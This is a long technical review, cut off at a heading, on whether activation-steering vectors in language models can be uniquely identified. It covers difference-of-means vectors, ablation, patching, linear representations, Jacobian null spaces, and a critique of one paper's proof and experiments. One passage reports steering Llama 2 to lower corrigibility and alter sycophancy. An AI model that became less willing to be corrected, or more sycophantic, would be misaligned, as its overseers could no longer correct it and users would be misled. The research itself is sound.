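# Identifiability of steering interventions on language model activations

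## How steering edits a model's activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes between input and output. It doesn't change the model's weights, as fine-tuning does, or the text the model receives, as prompting does. Usually, a researcher computes one vector, often in a few minutes, and adds it to the model's internal state while the model runs. Researchers have used such vectors to reduce toxic text, shift sentiment and make a chatbot more or less likely to refuse requests. They also treat successful steering as evidence about how models work. For example, if adding a vector makes a model more truthful, that vector might be the model's own representation of truth. Identifiability concerns whether the evidence supports only that interpretation or is also consistent with others.

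### From tokens to logits

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, breaks the process into five steps. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one an ID number. The model looks up each ID in a learned table to get a starting vector, called the embedding, and adds information about the token's position. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing in context from other tokens. A final matrix turns the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

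An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard description of how activations change from layer to layer in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result to it, rather than overwriting it. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

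This additive structure makes steering easy. A vector that a researcher adds enters the same sum as the layers' contributions and stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model behaviour. No coordinate is special by design, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead.

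### Adding a vector

Write h for the activation at the chosen layer and position, v for a steering vector of the same length, and α for a number that sets the strength. Additive steering replaces

h → h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If F stands for everything those layers do, the logits change from F(h) to F(h + αv). A negative α pushes the other way. The edit is the same for every prompt, but its effect is not, because F is nonlinear. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes this point about reusing a fixed vector: what it does to the output depends on the activation it lands on and on the computation that follows.

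Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described an early, simple version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompt "Love", ran it again on "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations, it continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it.

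A vector computed from one pair of prompts is noisy, however. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs and added the resulting difference of means at every position after the user's prompt. Their method is now a common baseline.

### The difference-of-means vector

Take N pairs of prompts. In each pair one prompt shows the concept (say, formality) and the other does not, and the two are otherwise as alike as possible. Call their activations hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻. Now look for the one vector v that, added to each hᵢ⁻, brings it as close as possible to its partner. Measured by squared distance, the total miss is

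Σᵢ ‖hᵢ⁺ − (hᵢ⁻ + v)‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ − v) = 0, and therefore

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻),

which is the mean activation of the formal prompts minus the mean activation of the casual ones. Whatever the two members of a pair share drops out of the subtraction. Panickssery and colleagues exploited this by using the same multiple-choice question twice and varying only the answer letter at the end.

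Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, and four prompts gave these values:

| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| Formal request for a refund | (3, 2) |
| Casual request for a refund | (1, 1) |
| Formal invitation to dinner | (4, 5) |
| Casual invitation to dinner | (2, 6) |

The refund pair differs by (2, 1) and the dinner pair by (2, −1). Their average is v = (2, 0), because the differences in the second coordinate, which depends heavily on the topic, cancel. A new casual prompt with activation (1, 4) moves to (3, 4) at α = 1 and to (−1, 4) at α = −1. At α = 5 it moves to (11, 4), far from the activations of all four prompts. Many researchers first rescale v to length one, here (1, 0), so that α alone sets the size of the edit, as *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) explains.

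If the casual invitation were at (2, 4) instead of (2, 6), both differences would be (2, 1), and so would v. Steering would then raise both coordinates. The second coordinate might be part of formality in this model, or it might track length and the formal prompts happened to be longer. The calculation is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which one is true.

In real models, the method works well for some behaviours and hardly at all for others. Panickssery and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat on 50 held-out questions per behaviour and measured the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let developers change the model, the average was 0.45 with the vector subtracted, 0.57 with no steering and 0.83 with the vector added. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the averages were 0.56,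 0.63 and 0.60, so adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the probability slightly. Larger values of the multiplier α made the model's free-form text worse, so the team limited its range.

### Ablation, patching and probing

Directional ablation removes a direction from a model's activations, whereas steering adds one. It replaces h with h − (v̂·h)v̂, where v̂ is v rescaled to length one, so the component of h along v̂ becomes zero. In the original four-prompt example, (3, 2) becomes (0, 2) and (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, but ablation shifts each one by an amount that depends on its component along v̂. If a behaviour survives ablation, it did not need that direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the same logic to study linguistic properties, removing a property from a model's representation and measuring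 the damage to its main task.

Activation patching overwrites an activation with a value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for it, including interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves one activation from the Eiffel Tower run, runs the Colosseum prompt again, and inserts the saved activation at the same layer and position. If the output moves towards "Paris", replacing that one activation was enough to cause the shift. The model computed the inserted value on a real input, which is not generally true of the steered activation h + αv.

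Probing does not change a model's activations. A researcher records them and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them. In the original example, the rule "first coordinate above 2.5" classifies all four prompts correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that such a success shows the information is present and decodable, but the model may never use it. An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

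### The linear representation hypothesis

Using one vector for every prompt makes sense if the concept corresponds to the same direction across prompts. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions, or at least linear subspaces, in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are encoded this way, from a weak one, in which some are. They find that much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify tools such as steering vectors.

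There is good evidence that models represent some concepts linearly. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations told black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations did encode the board linearly, but someone who tested only for black and white would have concluded otherwise. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence against linearity.

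Park and colleagues distinguished three versions of the linear representation hypothesis for a concept such as gender: that all contrasting pairs (king and queen, actor and actress) share a subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They showed that a suitable choice of inner product unifies the three. If this held at every layer, we could learn a lot from a working steering vector about how the model represents the concept. But Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only the last layer, and most steering happens in the middle of the network.

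The best-known exception is how models represent days of the week and months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange each set in order around a circle. No single steering vector can mean "one day later" on a circle, because seven such steps must return to the start, and adding the same nonzero vector seven times never does. The circle lies in a plane, so it is consistent with the version of the hypothesis that allows subspaces, but not with the version that additive steering relies on, in which each concept has one direction.

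In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations around the circle of days at an early layer. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. For example, moving Wednesday's activation part of the way towards Thursday hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle, with nothing meaningful between them.

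### Three claims

A paper that reports a successful steering vector v for some concept may be making any of three claims:

- **Behaviour:** adding v changes the model's outputs in the intended way.
- **Representation:** v is the direction in which the model encodes the concept.
- **Computation:** the model itself uses that direction when it works with the concept.

The behavioural claim is the easiest to test, by comparing outputs with and without the vector, preferably alongside random vectors of equal length. But a vector can pass this test without encoding the concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built their vectors from multiple-choice questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then froze the vectors and reassigned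 the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. The vectors still pushed four models towards the old letters, by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, and slightly away from the intended meaning, by 0.33. Under the original lettering the same vectors had scored 4.63, and nobody could have told from that score whether they carried a social judgement or a preference for a letter. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of judgements about everyday actions, however, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter.

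The way a model represents a concept also doesn't always show how it computes with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out what month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February in later layers. It doesn't go halfway round a circle of months, as a circular representation might suggest. When they patched part of the activation from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, sometimes with an extra 100 added, and never output a month. The reverse patch, from "6+8=" into a month question, made the model output February.

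Engels and colleagues had earlier changed a model's answers by editing the circle directly, and in early layers this worked nearly as well as replacing the whole activation. The two findings are compatible because the circle can encode the month in the question, so editing it changes the answer, while the model does the arithmetic elsewhere and in a different form. An experimenter could therefore find a real representation, steer with it successfully, and still be wrong about how the model reaches its answer.

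Most steering experiments measure outputs, which are evidence about behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that finding a vector that shifts outputs as intended does not, by itself, show which internal direction is responsible for the concept. If they are right, what must be true of the model or the experiment before a change in behaviour can support a claim about representation or computation?

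## What it means for a steering direction to be identifiable

A parameter of a statistical model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. In symbols, if P_θ is the distribution of the data when the parameter is θ, then P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ must imply θ₁ = θ₂. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple case where this fails. A program simulates a coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so μ = 1 with σ = 2 and μ = 3 with σ = 6 both give heads about 69% of the time. Someone who sees only the flips can work out the ratio but not μ or σ, whatever estimation method they use.

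Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the steering vector as the parameter. In their definition, two vectors v and v′ are observationally equivalent if

F(h(x) + αv) = F(h(x) + αv′)

for every prompt x and every strength α, where F again stands for all the layers after the edit. The vector v is identifiable if only rescaled copies of it can do the same job. Real experiments try some prompts and a few strengths, and usually compare a score instead of the full set of logits, so more vectors look equivalent than really are. A new test can expose the difference, as when Gao and colleagues reassigned the answer letters.

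### What the researcher can observe

Someone who sees only prompts and replies can estimate the model's next-token probabilities and nothing more. The rotation of the residual stream that Elhage and colleagues described does not change those probabilities. Steering along v in the original model therefore produces the same behaviour as steering along the rotated v in the rotated model, and no amount of text will show which version is running.

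Most steering research assumes access to the activations at one layer. This access fixes the coordinates and lets the researcher add any vector and observe the effect. Several vectors may still have the same effect, and Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many do, because later layers barely respond to some directions. Their definition compares only outputs, but a researcher with this access can also read the edited activation, where h + αv and h + αv′ differ. It therefore remains uncertain which vector represents the concept, even though the researcher can tell which one was added.

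With access to every layer and all the weights, a researcher can compute F exactly and calculate which vectors are equivalent. Those vectors remain equivalent, but this access provides new grounds for choosing among them. For example, if earlier layers write along v and never along v′, that is a reason to prefer v as the model's own direction, provided we define "own direction" as one the model writes along.

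### Hidden variables need extra assumptions

Claims about representation usually assume that some hidden quantity, such as the formality of a text, shapes the activations. Statisticians call this a latent variable and have long known that such variables are hard to determine from data. In classical factor analysis, the data are a linear mixture x = As of independent Gaussian variables s, each with variance one. For any rotation U, the variables Us have the same distribution as s, and the mixing matrix AUᵀ turns them into the same data. Hyvärinen and colleagues also point out that a Gaussian distribution is fixed by its means and covariances, and n variables have only about n²/2 distinct covariances, too few to determine the n² entries of A.

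If the hidden variables are independent and not Gaussian, the rotation is no longer arbitrary, and independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the variables up to order and scale. ICA relies on the mixing being linear. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; journal version 1999) proved that if the mixing can be any function, there are always infinitely many solutions.

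Their construction works for any two variables, such as people's heights and weights. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentile is spread evenly at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and the percentile together determine the weight, so they are a valid pair of independent sources for the data. Weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight are an equally valid pair. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, call the result absurd, since any observed variable can be taken as one of the hidden sources.

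Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a representation learning method can't identify independent latent variables from the data alone. If two or more such variables have a joint density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one, without changing the distribution. The team also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

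The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, but Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure a method can exploit. The theorem also assumes no labels, whereas a difference-of-means vector is computed from labelled pairs. But labels can't separate two concepts that differ together in every pair, such as formality and length in the earlier example.

### Grades of identifiability

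Since exact recovery is rarely possible, researchers ask what remains undetermined and whether it matters. Suppose a text has concept values c, and its activation is z = Ac. Each column of the matrix A is then the steering vector for one concept. A method that learns candidate vectors might recover the columns to any of these grades:

| Grade | What the method returns | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
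| Up to scale | One chosen column, rescaled | Its strength and perhaps its sign |
| Up to permutation and scaling | Every column, rescaled, in some order | Which concept each vector belongs to, its strength and its sign |
| Up to an invertible linear map | The columns of AL, for an unknown invertible matrix L | How each vector mixes the concepts |

An unknown scale is a small problem because a user can try several values of α, but it makes steering strengths hard to compare between studies. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours, while Turner and colleagues did not rescale theirs, so the same α produces a different edit in each study. An unknown order of the vectors is also manageable. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sparse Shift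 Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* adding each vector in turn and reading the generated text to see what changed.

### Why the linear grade is not enough for steering

Joshi and colleagues show what goes wrong with an unknown linear mixture. Raising the k-th learned coordinate by one adds the k-th column of AL to the activation. That column is a sum over the concepts j:

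L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + … ,

where aⱼ is the true steering vector for concept j. The edit therefore changes concept j by Lⱼₖ. Unless the column of L has a single nonzero entry, one learned vector moves several concepts at once, and it may move all of them.

Suppose there are two concepts, formality and length, with steering vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1). Writing matrices row by row,

A = [2 1; 0 1], L = [2 1; 1 1], AL = [5 3; 1 1].

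The method returns the columns of AL, which are (5, 1) and (3, 1). A text with formality 1 and length 3 has activation (2, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). In the learned coordinates, the same text is L⁻¹c = (−2, 5), which decodes to −2(5, 1) + 5(3, 1) = (5, 3). The reconstruction is perfect, so the problem can't be detected from the reconstruction error.

Raising the first learned coordinate by one changes the activation to (10, 4), which is 3(2, 0) + 4(1, 1). Formality rises from 1 to 3, as the user may have wanted, but length also rises from 3 to 4. Changing α can't isolate the change in formality, because it scales both changes together. With L = [0 3; −2 0], which only reorders and rescales, the first learned vector would lower length by 2 and leave formality unchanged.

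Raising the first learned coordinate by one and lowering the second by one changes only formality, since (5, 1) − (3, 1) = (2, 0). But finding this combination requires L⁻¹, and Joshi and colleagues point out that learning L⁻¹ takes pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, for each concept. An unsupervised method was supposed to make such labelled pairs unnecessary. The sparse shift method of Joshi and colleagues instead assumes sparsity to get from the linear grade to permutation and scaling.

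A linear probe fitted to the learned coordinates can undo the mixing by L during training, so it will classify texts as well as a probe fitted to the true concepts. Good probe accuracy is therefore not evidence that the individual coordinates are safe to steer with.

### What next-token training fixes

Language models turn out to reach the linear grade, in a limited sense. Their last step has the form

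p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x) is the final activation for the text x, and g(y) is the vector that the output matrix holds for token y, known as its unembedding. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out a symmetry in this formula. Choose any invertible matrix B and any constant vector β, and replace g(y) with Bg(y) + β and f(x) with B⁻ᵀf(x), where B⁻ᵀ is the inverse of B transposed. The new logit is

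(B⁻ᵀf(x))·(Bg(y) + β) = f(x)·g(y) + (B⁻ᵀf(x))·β.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves every probability unchanged. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same for every version.

Here are two such models with a four-word vocabulary, where "roi" and "reine" are French for "king" and "queen". For one text, the final activation is (1, 2) in Model 1 and (1, 1) in Model 2.

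| Token | Unembedding in Model 1 | Unembedding in Model 2 | Logit in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 |

Model 2 is Model 1 with B = [1 1; 0 1] and β = 0. Both give "reine" a probability of 64%, and their probabilities also match on every other text.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under one condition, this symmetry is the only freedom left. Individual weights are a lost cause, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights and not the function. So the theorem concerns f and g themselves. For any two tokens a and b,

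log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x),

because the normalising constant drops out of the difference. If two models f and f′ give the same probabilities, they agree on the left side and so on the right. Let d be the length of f(x). Take d pairs of tokens, and stack the differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a matrix G for one model and G′ for the other. Then G′ᵀf′(x) = Gᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible,

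f′(x) = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀf(x),

and the matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every text.

The invertibility requirement, known as the diversity condition, needs at least d + 1 tokens whose unembeddings differ in d independent directions. Llama 2 7B has enough tokens, with 32,000 for activations of 4,096 numbers, but their unembeddings could in principle still lie in a smaller subspace. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that in that case, only the parts of f and g that contribute to the dot product have to match up to a linear map. The rest of f can differ between the models in any way, even nonlinearly, without changing any probability. The theorem also covers models whose activations have different dimensions.

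Marconato and colleagues also ask which linear properties all equivalent models share. Suppose a linear probe on f(x) can predict how a model would answer "Is the text written in English?" after reading x. As long as the probe relies on parts of f that affect the output, either every equivalent model has this property or none does. Equivalent models are guaranteed to share parallel differences, such as those from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest", only within the part of f that affects the output. Yet researchers regularly find these parallel differences in plots of the full vectors, so Marconato and colleagues infer that something beyond the output distribution, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, narrows down which models we get in practice.

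These theorems assume that two models have exactly the same output distribution, but real models have limited capacity and finite data. Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained models come closer to a linear match as data and network size grow. The theorems also cover only the final activation. At the earlier layers where researchers usually steer, the activations of two models with identical outputs need not be linearly related. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) stresses that Roeder and colleagues relate one learned representation to another, not to the true variables behind the data. Two models' representations could therefore match perfectly up to a linear map while both mix formality with length.

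### Angles depend on the inner product

A model's behaviour does not determine the cosine similarity between its steering vectors. The four-word models behave identically, but their cosines differ. In Model 1, the step from "king" to "queen" is (1, 0) and the step from "king" to "roi" is (0, 1), so gender and language are orthogonal. In Model 2, the same steps are (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. Researchers often read a cosine near zero as a sign that two concepts are separate, but two models with the same behaviour can differ on this measure.

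The choice of steering vector changes too. Park and colleagues define the steering vector for a concept as one that, when added to f, raises the probability of that concept without changing any other concept that can vary independently of it. For gender, this is (1, 0) in Model 1. Adding the same step from "king" to "queen" in Model 2 would move the activation from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the logits from 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 2, 3, 5. The preference for "queen" over "king" rises from 1 to 2, as intended, but the preference for "roi" over "king" also rises, from 2 to 3, so the text shifts towards French. The vector that changes only gender in Model 2 is (1, −1), which gives logits of 0, 2, 2, 4.

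Yao and colleagues trace this to a difference between two kinds of vector. A steering vector is a displacement of the activation and changes with f. A probe's weights and a difference between unembeddings are vectors we take dot products with, and they change the opposite way. Both kinds are lists of d numbers, so it is easy to use one as the other, but doing so assumes a particular inner product.

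Directional ablation relies on the same assumption, since it subtracts a projection. Ablating the gender vector (1, 0) in Model 1 turns the activation (1, 2) into (0, 2), which removes the preference for "queen" over "king". In Model 2, the activation for the same text is (1, 1), which is orthogonal to the gender vector (1, −1), so ablating that vector changes nothing. Ablating corresponding vectors therefore has different effects in the two models, even though adding them has the same effect.

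Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product to suit the concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other, as gender and language can, while "English to French" and "English to Russian" can't. A causal inner product is one that makes all such pairs orthogonal. To estimate one, they assume that knowing one concept's value for a random vocabulary word says little about a separable concept's value, and arrive at

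⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀMw, with M = Cov(g)⁻¹,

where Cov(g) is the covariance of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. For Model 2 this gives M = [4 −4; −4 8]. Gender and language are now orthogonal, since (1, 0)M(1, 1)ᵀ = 4 − 4 = 0. Multiplying the step from "king" to "queen" by M gives (4, −4), which is the clean steering vector up to scale. So with the right inner product, a word difference can be turned into a steering vector.

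The principle doesn't determine a unique inner product, however. Orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 constraints on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for fixing the remaining d, so they take the most convenient choice. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) makes the more serious objection that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, and rescaling by the covariance pushes vectors towards being this close to orthogonal. Finding that gender and language are nearly orthogonal under this inner product is therefore weak evidence that it has captured their meaning.

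### Ambiguity between models and within one model

A steering vector is still unambiguous within a single trained model, because the weights fix the coordinates and the angle between two vectors is a definite number. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they argue that the angle is a fact about one set of weights, and that anyone who claims more should show that it holds across random seeds and training runs.

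Venkatesh and Kurapath's concern is about a single fixed model, and the two problems can occur separately. The gender vector differs between Models 1 and 2, but within each model only one direction, up to scale, changes gender without changing language. If Model 1's activations had a third coordinate in which every unembedding is zero, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −40) would all have exactly the same effect on the output.

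## The argument that many directions have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that real language models behave like the example with a third coordinate. For any steering vector v, they say, infinitely many vectors in other directions would produce the same outputs. If so, steering experiments can't show which direction the model uses for a concept, however many prompts the researcher tries.

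### The proof

The later layers F are nonlinear, but they respond to a small enough edit almost linearly:

F(h(x) + αv) ≈ F(h(x)) + αJ(x)v.

Here J(x) is the Jacobian for prompt x, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation entry. Suppose it has a null space, so that Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n. Then

J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

for every number β, and each β gives a different vector with the same first-order effect. If activations have length d and J has rank r, the null space has d − r dimensions. With illustrative values of 4,096 and 3,100, Venkatesh and Kurapath get 996 dimensions in which v can change freely.

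The algebra is correct, but the proposition doesn't follow from its stated assumptions. These are that F is smooth, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the concept, and that J has rank at least one, so that steering does something. None of them requires J to have a null space. A model whose later layers copied the activation to the output would satisfy all three, yet no two vectors would be equivalent in it. In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the proof needs a null space of at least one dimension. They also give a second argument, based on transforming the activations and the next layer's weights together, but they note that this is impossible with a frozen model.

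The linear approximation also limits the proof. For example, a model with the single output F(h₁, h₂) = h₁ + h₂² has the Jacobian (1, 0) at the activation (1, 0). The direction (0, 1) is therefore a null direction, and the proof treats v = (1, 0) and v′ = (1, 1) as equivalent. Steering with v gives an output of 1 + α, and steering with v′ gives 1 + α + α². At α = 0.1 the outputs are 1.10 and 1.11, which are hard to tell apart, but at α = 2 they are 3 and 7. Observational equivalence requires equal outputs at every strength, whereas the proof shows only that the outputs start to change at the same rate.

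### The null space must be the same for every prompt

If two vectors v and v′ are equivalent, differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to α at α = 0 gives J(x)v = J(x)v′ for every prompt x. Their difference must therefore lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. The proof skips this requirement because it defines the null space for a single matrix J and then applies it to all prompts.

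Two small Jacobians show why it matters:

J₁ = [1 0; 2 0], J₂ = [0 1; 0 3].

The output ignores the second coordinate on the first prompt and the first coordinate on the second prompt. The vectors v = (1, 1) and v′ = (1, 6) both change the logits by (1, 2) on the first prompt, but on the second, v changes them by (1, 3) and v′ by (6, 18). Each matrix has a nonzero null space, but the two null spaces share only the zero vector, so these two prompts are enough to rule out any other vector with the same effect as v.

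Llama and Qwen models rescale the last layer's activation to a standard size before computing the logits. Stretching that activation therefore has practically no effect on the output, so each prompt's own activation h(x) is a null direction for that prompt. But this direction differs between prompts because their activations differ.

GPT-2 has a null direction that all prompts share. Each of its layers subtracts the mean of the activation's entries before using them, and so does the final step before the logits. Adding the same constant to every entry therefore doesn't change the logits on any prompt or at any strength, so v and v + β(1, 1, …, 1) satisfy the full definition of equivalence. However, this is only one dimension out of hundreds, and Llama and Qwen don't subtract the mean.

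For many prompts, Venkatesh and Kurapath stack the Jacobians into one tall matrix, whose null space is the intersection of the separate ones. They then suppose that all the prompts share a null space, and illustrate this with a model in which every prompt "measures" coordinates 1 to 3,200 and misses the other 896. They don't test whether any real model is like this. Two randomly oriented 896-dimensional null spaces in a 4,096-dimensional space would intersect only at zero, because 896 + 896 is far less than 4,096. But the same weights produce all of a model's Jacobians, so the real null spaces, if there are any, are probably not randomly oriented, and their overlap would have to be measured.

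There is some evidence that Jacobians vary considerably between prompts. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed them from the middle layer to the final layer of four open models, using encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and news. The average Jacobian had different singular values from the individual Jacobians. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of a set of orthogonal input directions.) Averaging can also hide an effect. If a direction raises a logit by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another, its average effect on the two prompts is zero.

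A safer check is to add up J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the prompts, because this sum is zero along a direction only if every Jacobian maps that direction to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in their appendix that no finite amount of data can resolve the ambiguity, because the data carry no information about v along a null direction. This is right for one Jacobian but not always for several. The information matrix for J₁ is proportional to [5 0; 0 0], which contains no information about the second coordinate. J₂ contributes [0 0; 0 10], so the total, [5 0; 0 10], contains information about both coordinates.

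### Weak directions are not null directions

A typical Jacobian J may have no null space. With 50,000 tokens and activations of 4,000 numbers, it has far more rows than columns, so it can easily have full rank. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that J probably has a much lower *effective* rank, which is the number of singular values above some threshold, such as one ten-thousandth of the largest. The research they cite mostly concerns how a network's loss depends on its weights, not how logits depend on activations. More importantly, a direction below the threshold still has a weak effect, and the formula d − r for the size of the null space requires the exact rank.

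Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 text samples. The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, was roughly 100 to 1,000 in layers 5 to 19 and 100,000 to 1,000,000 in layers 20 to 31. A matrix with a finite condition number is invertible, and so is a product of such matrices, so these measurements imply that an edit at a middle layer never disappears completely in the later layers. However, they computed the Jacobians with each token attending only to itself, which leaves out the effect of context.

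The same measurements do show that a few directions dominate. Fernando and Guitchounts use a different version of effective rank, which weights each direction by its squared singular value. It was about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together. They describe this as about seven directions surviving from start to finish, which is an overstatement because a matrix can have a low effective rank without having a null space. For example, a matrix with singular values 100, 1, 1 and 1 has no null space, but its effective rank on their measure is 1.003. A unit step along one of its weak directions has an effect 1% as large as a unit step along the strong one, so a step 100 times longer has an effect of the same size.

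Venkatesh and Kurapath also appeal to the low dimensionality of neural network representations. But even if activations vary along only a few directions, that doesn't show which directions affect the later layers. For example, if the first coordinate of the activations ranges from −10 to 10, the second ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, and the model's output equals the second coordinate, then almost all the variance lies in a direction with no effect on the output. Ostrow and colleagues prove a related result, that the singular values of the averaged Jacobian don't determine how much of the activation variance the corresponding directions explain.

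However, in the four models that Ostrow and colleagues studied, the directions of highest variance had much larger effects than random ones. This makes variance a rough guide to which directions matter, but the others may still have an effect.

### What the experiments compared

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested for null directions indirectly, by checking whether adding a random orthogonal vector to a steering vector changes its effect. They steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 12 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16 for formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and added the random vector to form v′. Then, for each of 100 new prompts, they generated ten replies with v and ten with v′. They scored each reply between 0 and 1 using word lists and features such as sentence length.

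The team measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.08 across the traits for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama.

But Venkatesh and Kurapath roughly estimate that only 20% to 25% of a random vector's squared length would lie in the null space, and the later layers would respond to the rest. They explain that this remaining part pushes the output in no consistent direction, so the steering effect persists. This is a sensible explanation of why the score barely changes, and it doesn't require a null space.

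Suppose, for example, that a model's Jacobian has no null space and that the formality score depends only on the activation's component along one direction w. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions is nearly orthogonal to w, so adding it hardly changes the score. The vectors v and v′ would therefore appear equivalent in the experiment, even though exactly one direction determines formality and the random vector may have changed everything else about the text.

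The random vector was probably short, too. Venkatesh and Kurapath say they chose its size so that v′ has about the same length as v. Since the two parts are at right angles, Pythagoras gives

|v′|² = |v|² + |addition|²,

and the lengths can match only if the addition is small. If v′ is 2% longer than v, for instance, the addition is a fifth as long as v, and the cosine between v and v′ is 0.98. The test then compares a steering vector with a near copy of itself. The appendix describes the addition as having length one, which would also be small next to a long steering vector.

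### Whether the steering vector did anything

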